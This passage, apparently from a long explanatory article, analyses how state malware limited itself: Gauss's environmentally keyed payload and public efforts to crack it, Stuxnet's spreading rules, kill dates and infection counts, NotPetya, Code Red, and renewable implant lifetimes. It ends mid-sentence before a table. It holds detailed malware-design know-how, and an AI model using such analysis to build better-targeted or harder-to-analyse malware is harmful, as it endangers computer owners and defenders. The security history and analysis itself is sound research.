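The counter went up by one for each of the three encrypted sections, so each section had its own key. After decrypting a section, Godel checked two positions for a fixed four-byte number and continued only if the number was in one of them. It then ran the code at the start of the first section. That code probably decrypted a larger block, which Kaspersky believes is the actual payload.

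Like the double hash in Riordan and Schneier's formula, the second salt keeps the stored value from revealing the key. Kaspersky published samples of four versions of the module, each with its own pair of salts and its own stored value. An analyst therefore has to test every guess separately against each version, and cannot tell whether all four were meant for the same computer.

### The public attempt to open it

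Kaspersky tried millions of combinations of known path and folder names, then published the details in August 2012 and asked cryptographers for help. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, replied on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the company really needed somebody with a world-class graphics card. MD5 and RC4 were both old, but he didn't expect their flaws to help. He thought that if anyone opened the payload, they would do it by searching through possible names.

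Jens Steube, who wrote the password-cracking program Hashcat, released a tool for this search at the end of the year. Steube's *oclGaussCrack* gives the tool's speed as 489,000 guesses a second on one graphics card, against 14,000 on an ordinary processor. Goodin notes that such cards can usually test billions of MD5 guesses a second, so the 10,000 repetitions greatly slowed the search. They delayed the malware itself very little. A computer with 30 path entries and three qualifying folders gives about a thousand pairs, which the ordinary processor could test in a tenth of a second.

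For an outsider, the number of guesses is the number of possible paths times the number of possible folder names. Suppose that the folder name is a string of Arabic letters, of which there are 28. Each additional letter multiplies the work by 28. At Steube's speed, a complete search would take this long:

| Letters in the folder name | Possible names | Time if the path is known | Time with 1,000 possible paths |
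|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 482 million | 16 minutes | 11 days |
| 8 | 378 billion | 9 days | 24 years |
| 10 | 296 trillion | 19 years | 19,000 years |

A thousand cards would cut the 24 years to nine days, but two more letters in the name would nearly cancel the gain. The cryptographer Karsten Nohl told Goodin that trying every string would "literally take forever."

Using lists of real names makes the search much smaller. One card could pair a million known paths with a million known folder names in about 24 days. Kaspersky's first attempt was tiny by comparison, since the card would get through ten million guesses in about twenty seconds, so its failure is weak evidence that the encryption is strong. The searchers lacked the right list. As Nohl pointed out, nobody has a complete list of Windows programs, and the target may use software that its owner wrote for himself. In Threatpost's *Tool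 Aids in Cracking Mysterious Gauss Malware Encryption*, Steube said he hoped others would write a program to generate good candidates. Costin Raiu of Kaspersky suggested asking the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for data.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly decrypted the payload. Kali Linux's *oclgausscrack* page, updated in December 2025, still offers the tool to security testers. A government or a victim could have decrypted the payload without announcing it, and anyone with a copy of the target's disk could do so in moments.

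Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky warned in Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (2012) that even a decrypted payload might not show which system the attackers were targeting. This would be true if someone found an RC4 key directly. Someone who guessed the strings correctly instead would know the folder name and the path, though these might still not identify the organization.

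### What the encryption prevents

The main benefit of this encryption is that the payload cannot run by mistake on a computer that lacks the right strings. Stuxnet's leftover code for the 417 controllers kept running even though its check was missing. A keyed payload cannot do this, because without the key it has no usable instructions. Credentials that work only on named systems apply the same principle to AI agents, because they withhold access to other systems instead of merely forbidding it.

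Encryption also keeps the makers' work from rivals, and Schouwenberg said in 2012 that there was no copy of Gauss. Green presumed that the designers had learned from the exposure of Stuxnet's code. Secrecy is at least as plausible a motive as concern for bystanders. Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode told Dark Reading that the makers seemed to want to keep something dangerous from running amok, but he inferred this from the encryption itself. Kaspersky noted that the encrypted block was large enough to hold sabotage code like Stuxnet's, but its size doesn't show that it held any.

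The encryption restricted only Godel's payload. On every computer where it ran, the rest of the module collected extensive system information and wrote it to a hidden file on the USB stick. Goodin thought it fair to assume that the attackers had spied on their target for months or years before they wrote the test. Surveys like this could have supplied the path and folder names they needed, in which case the payload's precision depended on earlier, indiscriminate spying.

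In 2005 the French researcher Éric Filiol had already described a stricter design, a four-stage virus called Bradley. According to Quarkslab, the first stage collects information from its surroundings and erases the virus if the result is wrong. Otherwise, it produces the key to the second stage, which contains defenses against antivirus software. The second stage produces the key to the third, which infects other machines, and the third produces the key to the payload.

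Bradley encrypts the code that spreads the virus as well as the code that does the damage. A copy that lands on the wrong computer infects nothing and disappears before an analyst can study it. But such a virus could not spread through unrelated machines to reach its target, as Stuxnet probably did to cross the air gap at Natanz, so someone would have to deliver it directly. Godel's design gave it more reach but left it more exposed. It also had fewer layers of protection, and Quarkslab judged that whoever broke the first would have access to everything.

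### Exact matches and hidden conditions

A hash can only test whether two inputs are identical. Stuxnet 1.x could tolerate some changes at the plant because it checked for a minimum count and a range of speeds, but Godel's target would stop matching if somebody renamed the folder, moved the program or reinstalled it under another user's name. The malware could not detect a near miss, so its operators could not have known whether the target had changed or the USB stick had never reached it.

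Riordan and Schneier proposed a partial answer to this problem called secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces so that any sufficiently large group of them can rebuild it. A designer could tie five pieces to five features of the target and require any three, so the payload would still open if two features changed. Secret sharing also makes the target easier to guess, because an analyst has to guess only three features instead of five. Quarkslab found no sign of this technique in Gauss.

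An exact match also may not be unique to one computer. If Godel's folder belongs to a commercial product that installs itself in a standard place, every customer with the same path entry also has the key. Outsiders cannot estimate how many computers that would be. They also cannot see what the payload would do once it opened, including whether it would spread further or ever stop. Anyone could inspect Stuxnet's conditions, and analysts who did so found strict checks for the 315 controllers and unguarded code for the 417. With Godel, outsiders could not verify a government's claim that it had limited the weapon to one lawful target.

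The target itself is in a better position to investigate. Riordan and Schneier conceded that an opponent who has both the program and the environment it was made for can recover everything, though they thought this often did not matter. For state malware, it means that encryption can hide the payload from everyone except the victim, who has the most reason to study and reuse it. Boldizsár Bencsáth, of the Budapest laboratory that identified Duqu, did not expect anyone to crack Godel without more information from victims.

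### Later uses

Other spying tools have tied their payloads to single machines. GrayFish belonged to the Equation Group, hackers with apparent links to the US National Security Agency. According to *How “omnipotent” hackers tied to NSA hid for 14 years* (2015), GrayFish encrypted its payload with a key made by taking an identifier unique to the computer's file system and hashing it 1,000 times. To read the payload, researchers needed a raw copy of the disk from each infected machine.

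MITRE ATT&CK's *Execution Guardrails*, part of a public catalog of attackers' methods, lists ten groups and tools under environmental keying. APT41, a hacking group that researchers link to China, made a key partly from the serial number of the victim's disk volume. ROKRAT decrypts important parts of itself only on a computer with a specific name. The catalog's definition of environmental keying requires cryptography, but the list also includes Pikabot, which simply stops running if the system uses one of several languages, such as Russian or Georgian.

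Some of these tools use encryption for a different purpose than Godel did. InvisiMole encrypts its components after it reaches a computer, using a Windows function that ties them to that machine, so its operators do not need to know anything about the machine in advance. The encryption stops an analyst from opening the files elsewhere, but it does not restrict which computers the operators infect. A payload locked to one machine is therefore not by itself evidence of careful targeting.

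MITRE ATT&CK advises defenders not to try to block environmental keying, for two reasons. Attackers can make a key from almost any feature of a computer, so there is no standard set of features to protect. Interfering with the keying could also remove a protection for computers the attackers never meant to reach.

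## Limits on how far the malware spreads

Target checks and environmental keys restrict where the payload runs, but not which computers the malware copies itself to. Stuxnet's sabotage code would attack only motors that met strict criteria, yet very few of the computers the worm infected can have had anything to do with uranium. Its designers did write rules to limit copying, but these were much looser than the rules for the payload.

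### Stuxnet's rules for copying itself

Stuxnet 1.x spread over networks, on removable drives and inside Step 7 project files. On a network, it used shared folders, a flaw in Windows file sharing, a flaw in the Windows print service, and database servers that ran WinCC, the Siemens software for monitoring a plant. Symantec describes all of its spreading methods as confined to the local network. The worm could move between computers inside a company, but it could not pick a computer across the internet and infect it on its own.

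Symantec lists no cap on how many computers the worm could infect inside a network. Most of the conditions on its spread look like precautions against being noticed or wasting effort. The worm used the file-sharing flaw only if the antivirus definitions dated from before January 2009, and it stopped using the print service flaw in June 2011.

The rules for removable drives were stricter:

- The worm stopped infecting drives once its infection of a computer was 21 days old.
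- It deleted its files from a drive after that drive had infected three computers.
- It skipped drives with less than 5 megabytes free or fewer than three files, and drives it had infected only moments before.

A USB stick may have reached its limit on May 11, 2010, when three computers in one Iranian organization became infected. Symantec believes somebody had plugged the same stick into all three, the most that the normal rule would let it infect.

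The makers stored most of these values in a block of settings, separate from the main code, so they could change a limit without rewriting the worm. One setting made the worm clean drives instead of infecting them. In the April 2010 build, they set a later cutoff date for spreading by USB.

The worm also looked for the number 19790509 in the Windows registry, a database of system settings, and exited if it found it. Symantec thinks the number was probably a "do not infect" marker. If so, the makers could have used it to protect their own computers, or any others they could reach before the worm did.

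### Why a cap on each drive does not cap the total

Suppose that each infected computer passes the worm to *d* drives, and that each drive infects *m* new computers. One infected computer then leads to

R = d × m

new ones. Stuxnet's rule held *m* to three at most. Nothing held down *d*, apart from the 21 days in which a computer could infect drives.

If each computer infects one drive and each drive infects three new computers, R is 3 and the number of newly infected computers triples with every generation, even though no drive exceeds its limit. The tenth generation has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 computers, which brings the total, including the first computer, to 88,573.

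This is only an illustration. Real drives often go back to computers that already have the worm, many computers never see a shared drive, and Stuxnet also spread over networks. But the formula shows that, for the cap to make spread by drives die out without outside help, R had to be below 1. With three infections per drive, that requires fewer than one in three infected computers to pass the worm to a drive. The average outbreak from one starting point is then 1/(1 − R) computers, or ten if R is 0.9.

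The 21-day rule has the same weakness if the clock restarted on each new computer, as Symantec's description implies. Even if each computer infected a drive only on the last permitted day, and that drive was plugged into the next computer immediately, ten generations would take only 210 days.

To limit the total number of infections, each copy of the worm would have to carry the limit with it. For example, a counter could start at four and drop by one with each new generation, and the worm would stop copying itself at zero. If each infected computer passed the worm to three others, one starting point could lead to at most 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 infections. Stuxnet carried the information needed for such a rule, because each copy contained a log of the computers that its ancestors had infected. Symantec describes no rule that used the log in this way.

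The designers had a practical reason to avoid a strict counter, since they probably could not know how many steps lay between the first computer and an isolated one at Natanz. A worm that stopped after four generations might not have reached it. Limiting the total number of infections protects bystanders but creates a real chance of missing the target.

### What Symantec counted

Symantec's two sets of figures come from different sources, and accounts of Stuxnet sometimes mix them.

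The count of about 100,000 infected computers, 60 percent of them in Iran, comes from Symantec's monitoring of connections to the malware's command-and-control servers, which began on July 20, 2010. By September 29, Symantec had seen connections from more than 40,000 external IP addresses in over 155 countries. The monitoring missed computers that could not reach those servers, including the air-gapped machines the designers most wanted to infect. It also stopped detecting new infections in Iran on August 22, most likely because Iran had blocked the connections. The true number of infections was therefore probably higher, and Iran's share may have been too.

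The log inside the worm provides the history of about 12,000 infections, from ten starting points in five organizations. By February 2011 Symantec had collected 3,280 different samples, whose combined logs contained 1,800 network domain names. Unlike the traffic count, this history shows which computer infected which, but it covers only chains from which somebody recovered a sample. Very few samples were of the June 2009 build, perhaps because newer versions had replaced it. In the reconstructed chains, most computers infected only one other. Symantec attributes this partly to the worm's limits, but thinks missing samples may explain more of it.

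Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) used more than 2,000 samples to name the five organizations. Four were almost certainly Iranian companies that worked in industrial automation: Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed. The fifth had the domain name Kala. Kaspersky thought it was most probably Kalaye Electric, the main manufacturer of Iran's centrifuges, but could not rule out another company.

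How far the worm spread varied greatly from one company to another. In Kaspersky's logs, it never left Neda or Control-Gostar Jahed. It infected Behpajooh three times. The infections of June 2009 and May 2010 hardly spread, but the one of March 23, 2010, caused the worldwide outbreak. On April 24 the worm passed from Behpajooh to a network that Kaspersky believes belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, which had many computers and dealt with dozens of other firms. Within two or three months it had spread to thousands of systems, and by July this branch of the infection had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.

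The March 2010 build accounts for 69 percent of the infections Symantec recorded. The April build was almost identical, so its rules for copying cannot explain why it spread so much less. Symantec suggests that the March infection may have started in a department with weaker security, or that the samples may be skewed. If the difference was real, the total number of infections depended mostly on which companies the first victims did business with, and the designers could influence that only by choosing where to start.

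### How spreading became more aggressive

Stuxnet 0.5 spread only through Step 7 project files, on the computer's own disk and on any drive plugged into it. Langner points out that a computer could be infected only if somebody opened such a file in the engineering software. This acted as a rough target check at the point of infection, because almost every victim would have been somebody who programmed Siemens controllers. It did not limit how far the malware could travel, because people could pass on infected project files by email, as McDonald and colleagues note.

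Later versions kept this method and added others:

| Way of spreading | Stuxnet 0.5 | June 2009 | March and April 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 7 project files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removable drives | Only inside project files | Through the Windows Autorun feature | Through a flaw in Windows shortcuts |
| Shared network folders | No | Yes | Yes |
| Flaws in file sharing and printing | No | Yes | Yes |
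| WinCC database servers | No | Yes | Yes |

After the change to the shortcut flaw, Windows ran the worm as soon as somebody viewed the drive's contents. According to iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected*, the 2009 build had not spread well enough to meet all of its creators' goals, while the shortcut flaw could let malware spread extremely widely.

Nobody outside the operation knows why the makers loosened the limit. Langner suggests two possible reasons besides the search for secret enrichment sites: the makers may have lost the ability to infect the computers of authorized staff directly, or other contractors, to whom they had no access, may have installed the system that drove the centrifuge motors.

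Loss of access seems the most plausible of these, because it also accounts for the repeated attacks. The makers attacked Foolad Technic and Behpajooh again in 2010 with new builds, which would have been unnecessary if they still had somebody to carry the worm into the plant. But they might also have done so to update a worm already inside, or to steal more project files, which Stuxnet also collected.

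The later version of Stuxnet was harder to keep secret. Stuxnet 0.5 had looked much like an ordinary Siemens project, but Langner thinks even an inattentive researcher would have recognized from the later version's collection of Windows exploits that it was something important. VirusBlokAda reported the worm about fifteen weeks after its makers compiled the March 2010 build.

### The dispute over an escape from Natanz

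In June 2012, David Sanger of the New York Times gave a different explanation for the outbreak, based on interviews with people who had taken part in the operation. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015) reprints much of his article as a case for law students. In Sanger's account, the makers never intended the worm to leave Natanz. In the summer of 2010, shortly after they had sent in a new variant, an error in the code let the worm spread to an engineer's computer while it was connected to the centrifuges. When he later connected the computer to the internet, the worm did not detect that its surroundings had changed and began copying itself around the world. An American official told President Obama that the Israelis had probably modified the code, and Obama decided to continue the attacks.

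The infection log is evidence against this account. Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) reports that Liam O'Murchu, a Symantec researcher, concluded from the log that all the infections had started outside the plant. The dates also fit the account poorly, since the March 2010 build was already spreading among Iranian companies in April.

Larry Constantine, an engineer who had helped design some of the Step 7 tools, disputed Sanger's version. *Another Stuxnet Post* (Schneier, 2012) quotes his argument that the code on a controller contained only the payload, so a controller could not have infected the engineer's computer. Constantine added that Stuxnet could not spread over the internet and had never been widespread. The last claim was overstated, since Stuxnet infected computers in 155 countries. In the comments on the post, he accepted that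 he might be wrong about some details, including whether any of the worm's methods could work over the internet, but he stood by his point about controllers.

That point does not rule out an escape. The engineer could have picked up the worm from a colleague's USB stick or an infected project file, and a reporter might easily describe this as catching it from the centrifuges. The log does not rule one out either, because it shows where each chain of infections began, and a chain that began at a contractor could have entered Natanz and come out again. Symantec's history covers about 12,000 infections, while its monitoring found 100,000. Symantec also thinks at least one more version existed, because researchers found a driver that belongs to none of the three known builds.

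Still, the largest known branch ran from Behpajooh through the steelmaker, and can be explained without an escape from Natanz. The programming error that Sanger reports is also hard to match with the published code. If the worm "failed to recognize" that it had left the plant, it must have been designed to check that it was inside the plant before copying itself. Neither Symantec nor Langner describes such a check. They found detailed tests for when to attack a controller, but only counters and dates for when to spread. Kaspersky also blames "errors or design flaws" for the outbreak, but does not identify one.

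A simpler explanation is that the worm spread because its makers built it to. A December 2010 report by the Institute for Science and International Security, which D'Ascanio also reprints, called the wider outbreak apparently unintentional. But it traced part of the outbreak to the worm's design, which relied on spreading to reach an isolated control system on a removable drive. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an account in which contractors, whose security was weaker than the plant's, sooner or later carried the worm inside on their laptops and USB sticks. Contractors like these also work for other customers, so they could have carried it to other sites too, such as a steelworks.

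### What the spread cost other people

About 40 percent of the infected computers Symantec counted, or roughly 40,000, were outside Iran. The best-known victim outside Iran is Chevron, the American oil company. It told the Wall Street Journal in 2012 that it had found Stuxnet on its network in 2010, and a spokesman said the worm had done it no harm. The payload's checks had apparently worked, but Chevron still had to deal with a worm whose purpose nobody yet understood.

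Stuxnet also caused problems for companies whose computers it may never have entered. Its makers had signed its drivers with digital certificates belonging to two hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, so that Windows would accept the drivers as legitimate. According to Symantec's timeline, Verisign, a certificate issuer, revoked both certificates in July 2010. Microsoft had to fix the flaws that the worm used, and Symantec expected worms of this kind to keep spreading among computers whose owners did not install the fixes.

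Some critics also feared that such operations would destroy people's trust in the internet. In *Are Cyber Weapons Too Dangerous to Use?*, Rovner (2017) describes a study he and the computer scientist Tyler Moore did of what happened after Stuxnet and after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. Most people and companies went on using the internet as before. India, where Stuxnet had infected many computers, did not noticeably reduce its security cooperation with the United States. Rovner warns that the data, from 2015 and 2016, were incomplete. Stuxnet also damaged almost nothing outside its target, so the data are a poor guide to how people would react to a worm that did wider damage.

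### NotPetya

The destructive malware NotPetya appeared on June 27, 2017. The American and British governments later attributed it to the Russian military. The attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a program that many companies used to file Ukrainian taxes. It looked like ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files and demands money to restore them, but most victims had no working way to get their data back.

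NotPetya spread from the first infected computer through the victim's internal network, partly by using EternalBlue, an exploit stolen from the US National Security Agency. It also collected passwords from the computers it infected. Rovner explains that it used stolen credentials to pose as an administrator, which let it avoid detection and helped it spread so fast. It could therefore enter even computers whose owners had patched every known flaw.

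NotPetya did not search the open internet for victims, so in this respect its reach was about as limited as Stuxnet's. This limit did little to contain it because a multinational company's internal network can extend across dozens of countries. An office in Ukraine that used the tax program M.E.Doc could pass the worm to headquarters in Denmark without it leaving the company's network. Spreading the worm through M.E.Doc did select victims who did business in Ukraine, but like the phone numbers in Pegasus, this was only a rough substitute for the group the attackers presumably meant to hit.

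NotPetya's payload made its spread so harmful. Rovner notes that NotPetya, unlike Stuxnet, did not check its target, so it damaged almost every computer it entered.

The main exception was a local marker, a file named "perfc" in the Windows folder. NotPetya checked for this file before doing anything else and stopped if it was there. Its makers probably meant the check to keep the program from running twice on one computer. Researchers found the check on the day of the attack, and administrators could then protect a computer by creating an empty file with that name. But the file protected only the computer it was on, and somebody had to create it before the worm arrived. The registry number in Stuxnet had the same limitation.

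The most common estimate of the damage is 10 billion dollars. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed to Wired in 2018. The government published no calculation. Individual losses are easier to check. The Danish shipping company Maersk told investors in 2017 to expect a loss of 200 to 300 million dollars, and the drug company Merck claimed 1.4 billion from its insurers. Together these come to about a sixth of the White House figure. The rest depends on how one values the losses of many other firms, including small Ukrainian businesses that never published what the attack cost them.

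## Kill dates and other time limits

Stuxnet's counters did not cap the total number of infections, because each new copy restarted the count. A kill date avoids this problem because it is the same in every copy, so spreading should end everywhere on the same day, however many copies there are. But a date ends only the activities whose code checks it, and nobody has reported such a check in Stuxnet's sabotage code.

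### The date in Stuxnet's settings

Stuxnet 1.x stored its date in the same block of settings as its limits for removable drives. Symantec labels the field "Setup deadline." Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died*, a 2012 post on Kaspersky's research blog, prints its eight bytes. They use a standard Windows format that counts ten-millionths of a second from the start of 1601. Converted to days, the value is

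129,849,696,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 ÷ 86,400 = 150,289 days,

which is exactly midnight at the start of June 24, 2012, in universal time.

The worm checked this date at three points. The first check came early in installation, right after the check for the registry number that probably marked computers to leave alone. If the date had passed, the worm exited. Otherwise it wrote several encrypted files to the disk, then checked the date again before installing the drivers that would restart it along with Windows. These two checks ran moments apart, so their results could differ only if midnight fell between them. The third check came before the worm infected a removable drive, so the time limit also applied on computers infected years earlier.

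The operators could change the date after release, as they could the other settings. An infected computer could hold settings in two places, and the worm used the more recent ones. Infected computers also passed new settings to one another in updates, so the operators could have moved the deadline earlier or later on any computer an update could reach. Symantec found a later cutoff for USB spread in the April 2010 version than in the March version, so the operators did postpone one limit in a new build. McDonald and colleagues give June 24, 2012, as the date when all the 1.x versions stop infecting computers.

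Some of the worm's other date checks could be turned off. According to Symantec, one setting let the worm infect removable drives without checking a separate date for that method. The settings for spreading over networks had their own latest dates, each with a flag that controlled whether the worm checked it. This was convenient for the makers, but anyone who could edit the settings could also remove the limits.

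### Separate dates for separate activities

The two generations had at least five end dates between them:

| Version | Date | What ended |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | January 11, 2009 | Contact with the command-and-control servers |
| 0.5 | July 4, 2009 | Spread to other computers |
| 1.x | June 1, 2011 | Spread through the flaw in the Windows print service |
| 1.x | June 24, 2012 | Installation on new computers and, in the March 2010 build, copying to removable drives |
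| 1.x | January 1, 2030 | Spread through the flaw in Windows file sharing (the Windows Server service) |

For the 174 days between its two dates, Stuxnet 0.5 could infect new computers but no longer contacted its servers for updates. During that time, its operators could have changed the second date only by getting an updated copy onto a victim's network, for example on a USB stick. McDonald and colleagues note the gap but do not explain it.

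The makers seem never to have expected the 2030 date to matter, and the 2012 date made it irrelevant on any computer with a correct clock. After June 2012, an installed copy could still have used the file-sharing flaw to send the worm to a neighboring computer, but the new copy would have checked the 2012 date during installation and exited.

Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky said the worm's creators had decided that the 2012 date was the end of the mission (Lemos, 2012, *Stuxnet Includes Expiration Date to Halt Spread of Malware*). But Securelist infers from the dates that the attackers planned to update the worm well before June 2011 and to retire or replace it by June 2012.

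The earlier version's deadline lends some support to the idea of planned replacement. The makers compiled the first known 1.x build on June 22, 2009, twelve days before Stuxnet 0.5 was due to stop spreading. The new build infected its first victim the next day, almost exactly three years before its own deadline. The makers may have allowed three years for each generation and expected to have a newer version by then.

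The exact day has also been linked to past events, though a three-year term explains it at least as well. Securelist found a number in a Duqu driver that reads as June 24, 1982, the day a British Airways jumbo jet lost power in all four engines in volcanic ash. TechNewsWorld noted that the day was an anniversary of Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's election as president of Iran.

### What continued after June 24, 2012

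On June 24, 2012, Stuxnet stopped making new installations and infecting removable drives, but it remained on computers that already had it. Some accounts wrongly say that it erased itself that day. Stuxnet did contain an uninstall routine, but Symantec does not connect it to the deadline.

Symantec also does not describe a date check in the routine that looked for Siemens controllers every 15 minutes. An installed copy could presumably still have sabotaged a controller that an engineer first connected that July. The date would then have limited the worm's spread but not its damage, at least where it had already reached the right kind of computer.

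Stuxnet's code on a controller depended even less on the worm's Windows component. An engineer can disconnect the computer after programming a controller, and the controller runs by itself. Stuxnet's attack cycle ran on the controller, and its waits of almost 27 days allowed 13 or 14 attacks a year. Symantec describes no date or number of attacks after which this cycle ended.

Disconnecting the infected computer would still have weakened the operation. Each controller would then have run the attack on its own schedule, and an engineer using a clean computer could have found the added code, which the worm's Windows component normally hid.

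Eric Byres, chief technology officer of the industrial security company Tofino, told TechNewsWorld in July 2012 that Stuxnet was "more like neutered, rather than dead." He said it had stopped replicating but would continue its destructive work in any controllers it had infected. Iran had had two years to look for the code by then, and it is not publicly known whether any controllers at Natanz still contained it.

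Byres also thought the kill date came too late to make much difference to the worm's spread. He believed Stuxnet was pretty much finished as a spreading worm a month after its discovery, because antivirus companies quickly learned to detect it. The kill date came 738 days after VirusBlokAda reported the worm. If Byres is right, it mainly affected computers without up-to-date protection.

### Infected computers after the deadline

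Later research showed that the worm had not disappeared. SecurityWeek's *Stuxnet Still Present in Some Organizations* reported in 2015 on a count by Kleissner & Associates, a Czech security company. The company had acquired two of the worm's command-and-control domains and directed them to a sinkhole, a server defenders use to receive the traffic that infected machines send to a former command-and-control address.

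In 2013 and 2014, at least 153 infected machines contacted the sinkhole. Nearly half were in Iran, and others were in India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan and China. Six had software for developing industrial control systems. Kleissner's system also logged more than 200 infection records in 2015, about 45 percent of them from India and 33 percent from Iran. One infection can produce several records, so these figures do not show how many machines were infected.

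The 153 machines are about 0.15 percent of the roughly 100,000 that Symantec had counted by September 2010. The true number still infected was probably higher, since a sinkhole cannot detect a computer without an internet connection. The count also does not show when each machine was infected. Most of the infections presumably dated from before the deadline, but the worm could have spread afterward to computers set to the wrong date.

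These copies could still do harm after the worm expired, because they kept contacting their servers and Stuxnet could run any program a server sent back. Peter Kleissner, the company's founder, said the original attackers could no longer control the machines because his company owned the domains. He wrote in his paper that owning the domains would also let the company control the machines, and that a capable intelligence service could take control too.

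Stuxnet 0.5 stopped contacting its servers in January 2009, so its surviving copies would not have accepted commands from anyone who later acquired the domains. McDonald and colleagues found that an unrelated party had registered some of the addresses. Traffic to Kleissner's sinkhole shows that the later version had no effective limit of this kind.

### Dependence on the victim's clock

Stuxnet took the date from the clock of the computer it was on. Symantec cautions in its dossier that its history of infections could contain errors where a computer's clock was wrong. The best evidence of how wrong clocks affect a time limit comes from Code Red, an older worm that attacked web servers running Microsoft's IIS software in July 2001. Code Red left the phrase "Hacked by Chinese" on some web pages, but CAIDA, an internet research group in San Diego, found no evidence for or against the involvement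 of Chinese hackers.

Each copy of Code Red followed a monthly schedule based on the system clock. It spread from the 1st to the 19th, flooded a White House web address with traffic from the 20th to the 28th, and lay dormant for the rest of the month. The schedule relied on the clock as a kill date does, but it was not a kill date because it allowed the worm to spread again on the 1st of the next month.

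The date check worked on most machines. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) counted 359,104 infected computers on July 19, with more than 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. Most stopped searching for new computers to infect in the last hour before midnight in universal time, when the worm was due to change from spreading to attacking. Some stopped for other reasons, such as a restart or a repair, but the timing clearly points to the date check as the main cause. Moore and Shannon concluded that the worm would have infected more computers without the cutoff, although its growth was already slowing.

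At the end of July, network operators argued about whether the worm would return. On NANOG (2001), a mailing list for North American network operators, k claffy of CAIDA forecast that 100,000 to 300,000 machines would be infected again within a few hours of midnight on August 1. Others had claimed that the existing copies would sleep until someone restarted the computer, which would erase them. CERT, which coordinates responses to computer emergencies, warned that enough infected machines had wrong clocks to cause a new outbreak. One participant thought this less plausible. Sheldon (2001), in *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, accepted that doubt only "in the (statistical) abstract" and referred back to CERT.

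Logs from the time support CERT's warning. According to a message on the website of GRC, a software company, CERT and Marc Maiffret, one of the researchers who first analyzed the worm, had both confirmed that many servers with wrongly set clocks were still scanning for victims. Maiffret's logs showed thousands of these servers. If there were a few thousand, they made up about one percent of the machines infected on July 19.

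The worm did return, and Moore, Shannon and claffy observed about 275,000 addresses spreading it by midnight on August 1 (*Code-Red*). Wrong clocks can explain the restart even if every other copy was dormant. A server whose clock still showed a date early in the month would have kept searching through late July. Any new copy it planted on August 1 would have read the correct date and started spreading too.

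Very few servers with wrong clocks would have been enough to restart the outbreak. The worm tried about 11 random addresses a second, out of roughly 4.3 billion. With 275,000 vulnerable machines, about one try in 15,600 would succeed, so a single server would infect another about every 24 minutes at first, and each victim would then do the same. This does not prove that wrong clocks were the cause, because somebody could also have released the worm again.

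A fixed kill date is less fragile than Code Red's calendar. After June 24, 2012, Stuxnet could install itself only on a computer whose clock was behind. Suppose that each infected computer would otherwise infect *R* others, and that a share *p* of computers have clocks that still show a date before the deadline. The number of new infections per computer then becomes

R′ = R × p.

If *R* is 3 and *p* is one percent, R′ is 0.03, and the outbreak dies out almost at once. The worm can keep spreading only where *p* is at least 1/*R*, or one in three computers in this example. A few wrong clocks can therefore keep individual copies active without restarting the outbreak.

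This calculation assumes that wrong clocks are scattered at random. On an isolated network they may not be, because all the computers may take their time from one local source. If somebody has set that source back several years, *p* is close to 1 on that network. Ordinary drift would barely delay a deadline, since a clock that loses ten seconds a day falls behind by only about an hour a year. A dead battery that resets the clock, or an engineer who sets it back on purpose, can delay the deadline by years. A clock that is years ahead makes the worm exit too early.

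### Lifetimes that operators must renew

The spying program Duqu removed itself after a default period, which its operators could extend. Published reports give the default as 30 or 36 days.

In 2023, Kaspersky disclosed Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones that it had found on its own employees' phones. Kaspersky reported that the implant, the program that stayed on the phone after the break-in, deleted itself after 30 days unless the attackers extended the period. The implant existed only in the phone's memory, as Code Red did on web servers, so a restart erased it and the attackers had to infect the phone again.

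Default lifetimes and kill dates differ most when operators lose contact with their malware. If defenders seize the operators' servers, a program with a 30-day default lifetime disappears from every machine within 30 days of its last renewal. A program with a kill date can keep running until that date, which for Stuxnet was more than two years after its discovery. A default lifetime is fail-safe because it stops the program unless the operators renew it. Credentials for AI agents can work the same way, expiring unless someone renews them.

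A kill date also takes effect without contact, but the malware's makers have to decide at the start how long they will need it. If they want to avoid losing a useful operation, they will choose a late date, and everyone else will bear the consequences if the operation goes wrong. With a default lifetime, they can choose a short period and decide again each month, when they know more.

A default lifetime can also work with some inaccurate clocks that would defeat a kill date. If the malware measures the lifetime as the difference between two readings of the same clock, a constant error cancels out. A clock that is ten years behind delays a kill date by ten years but does not change the length of a 30-day lifetime. Setting the clock back during the period would delay either kind of limit.

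For a worm, a default lifetime has the same flaw as Stuxnet's 21-day limit on infecting drives. Each new copy starts its own period, so the outbreak can outlast any single infection. The makers could fix this by having each new copy inherit the original deadline, but that deadline would then be a kill date.

The two kinds of limit therefore suit different programs. Schouwenberg told Lemos that Stuxnet was autonomous, unlike Duqu and Flame. A program that spreads on its own needs a deadline that all its copies share, while operators who choose each victim can give each infection its own short time limit. A worm would ideally have both a default lifetime to remove abandoned copies and a kill date to end the outbreak. Adding a default lifetime to Stuxnet would have been technically easy, because its makers already had code that measured time from infection. Besides the 21-day limit, version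 0.5 had a driver that forced Windows to crash and restart 20 days after installation.

### Renewal behind an air gap

Stuxnet's makers had a practical reason not to add a time limit that operators must renew. Malware on a phone or an office computer can contact its operators' server over the internet, so renewal takes one short message. Stuxnet's targets were behind an air gap, so somebody would have had to carry each renewal inside.

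Infected computers that update each other reduce this work, because one delivery can renew every infected machine on the same network. But according to Symantec, most of the computers that engineers used to program controllers were not on any network. Each of those would have needed a separate delivery by infected drive or project file.

A longer lifetime requires fewer deliveries but lets abandoned copies run longer. For an operation of three years, or 1,095 days, with each renewal arriving on the last possible day, the figures are:

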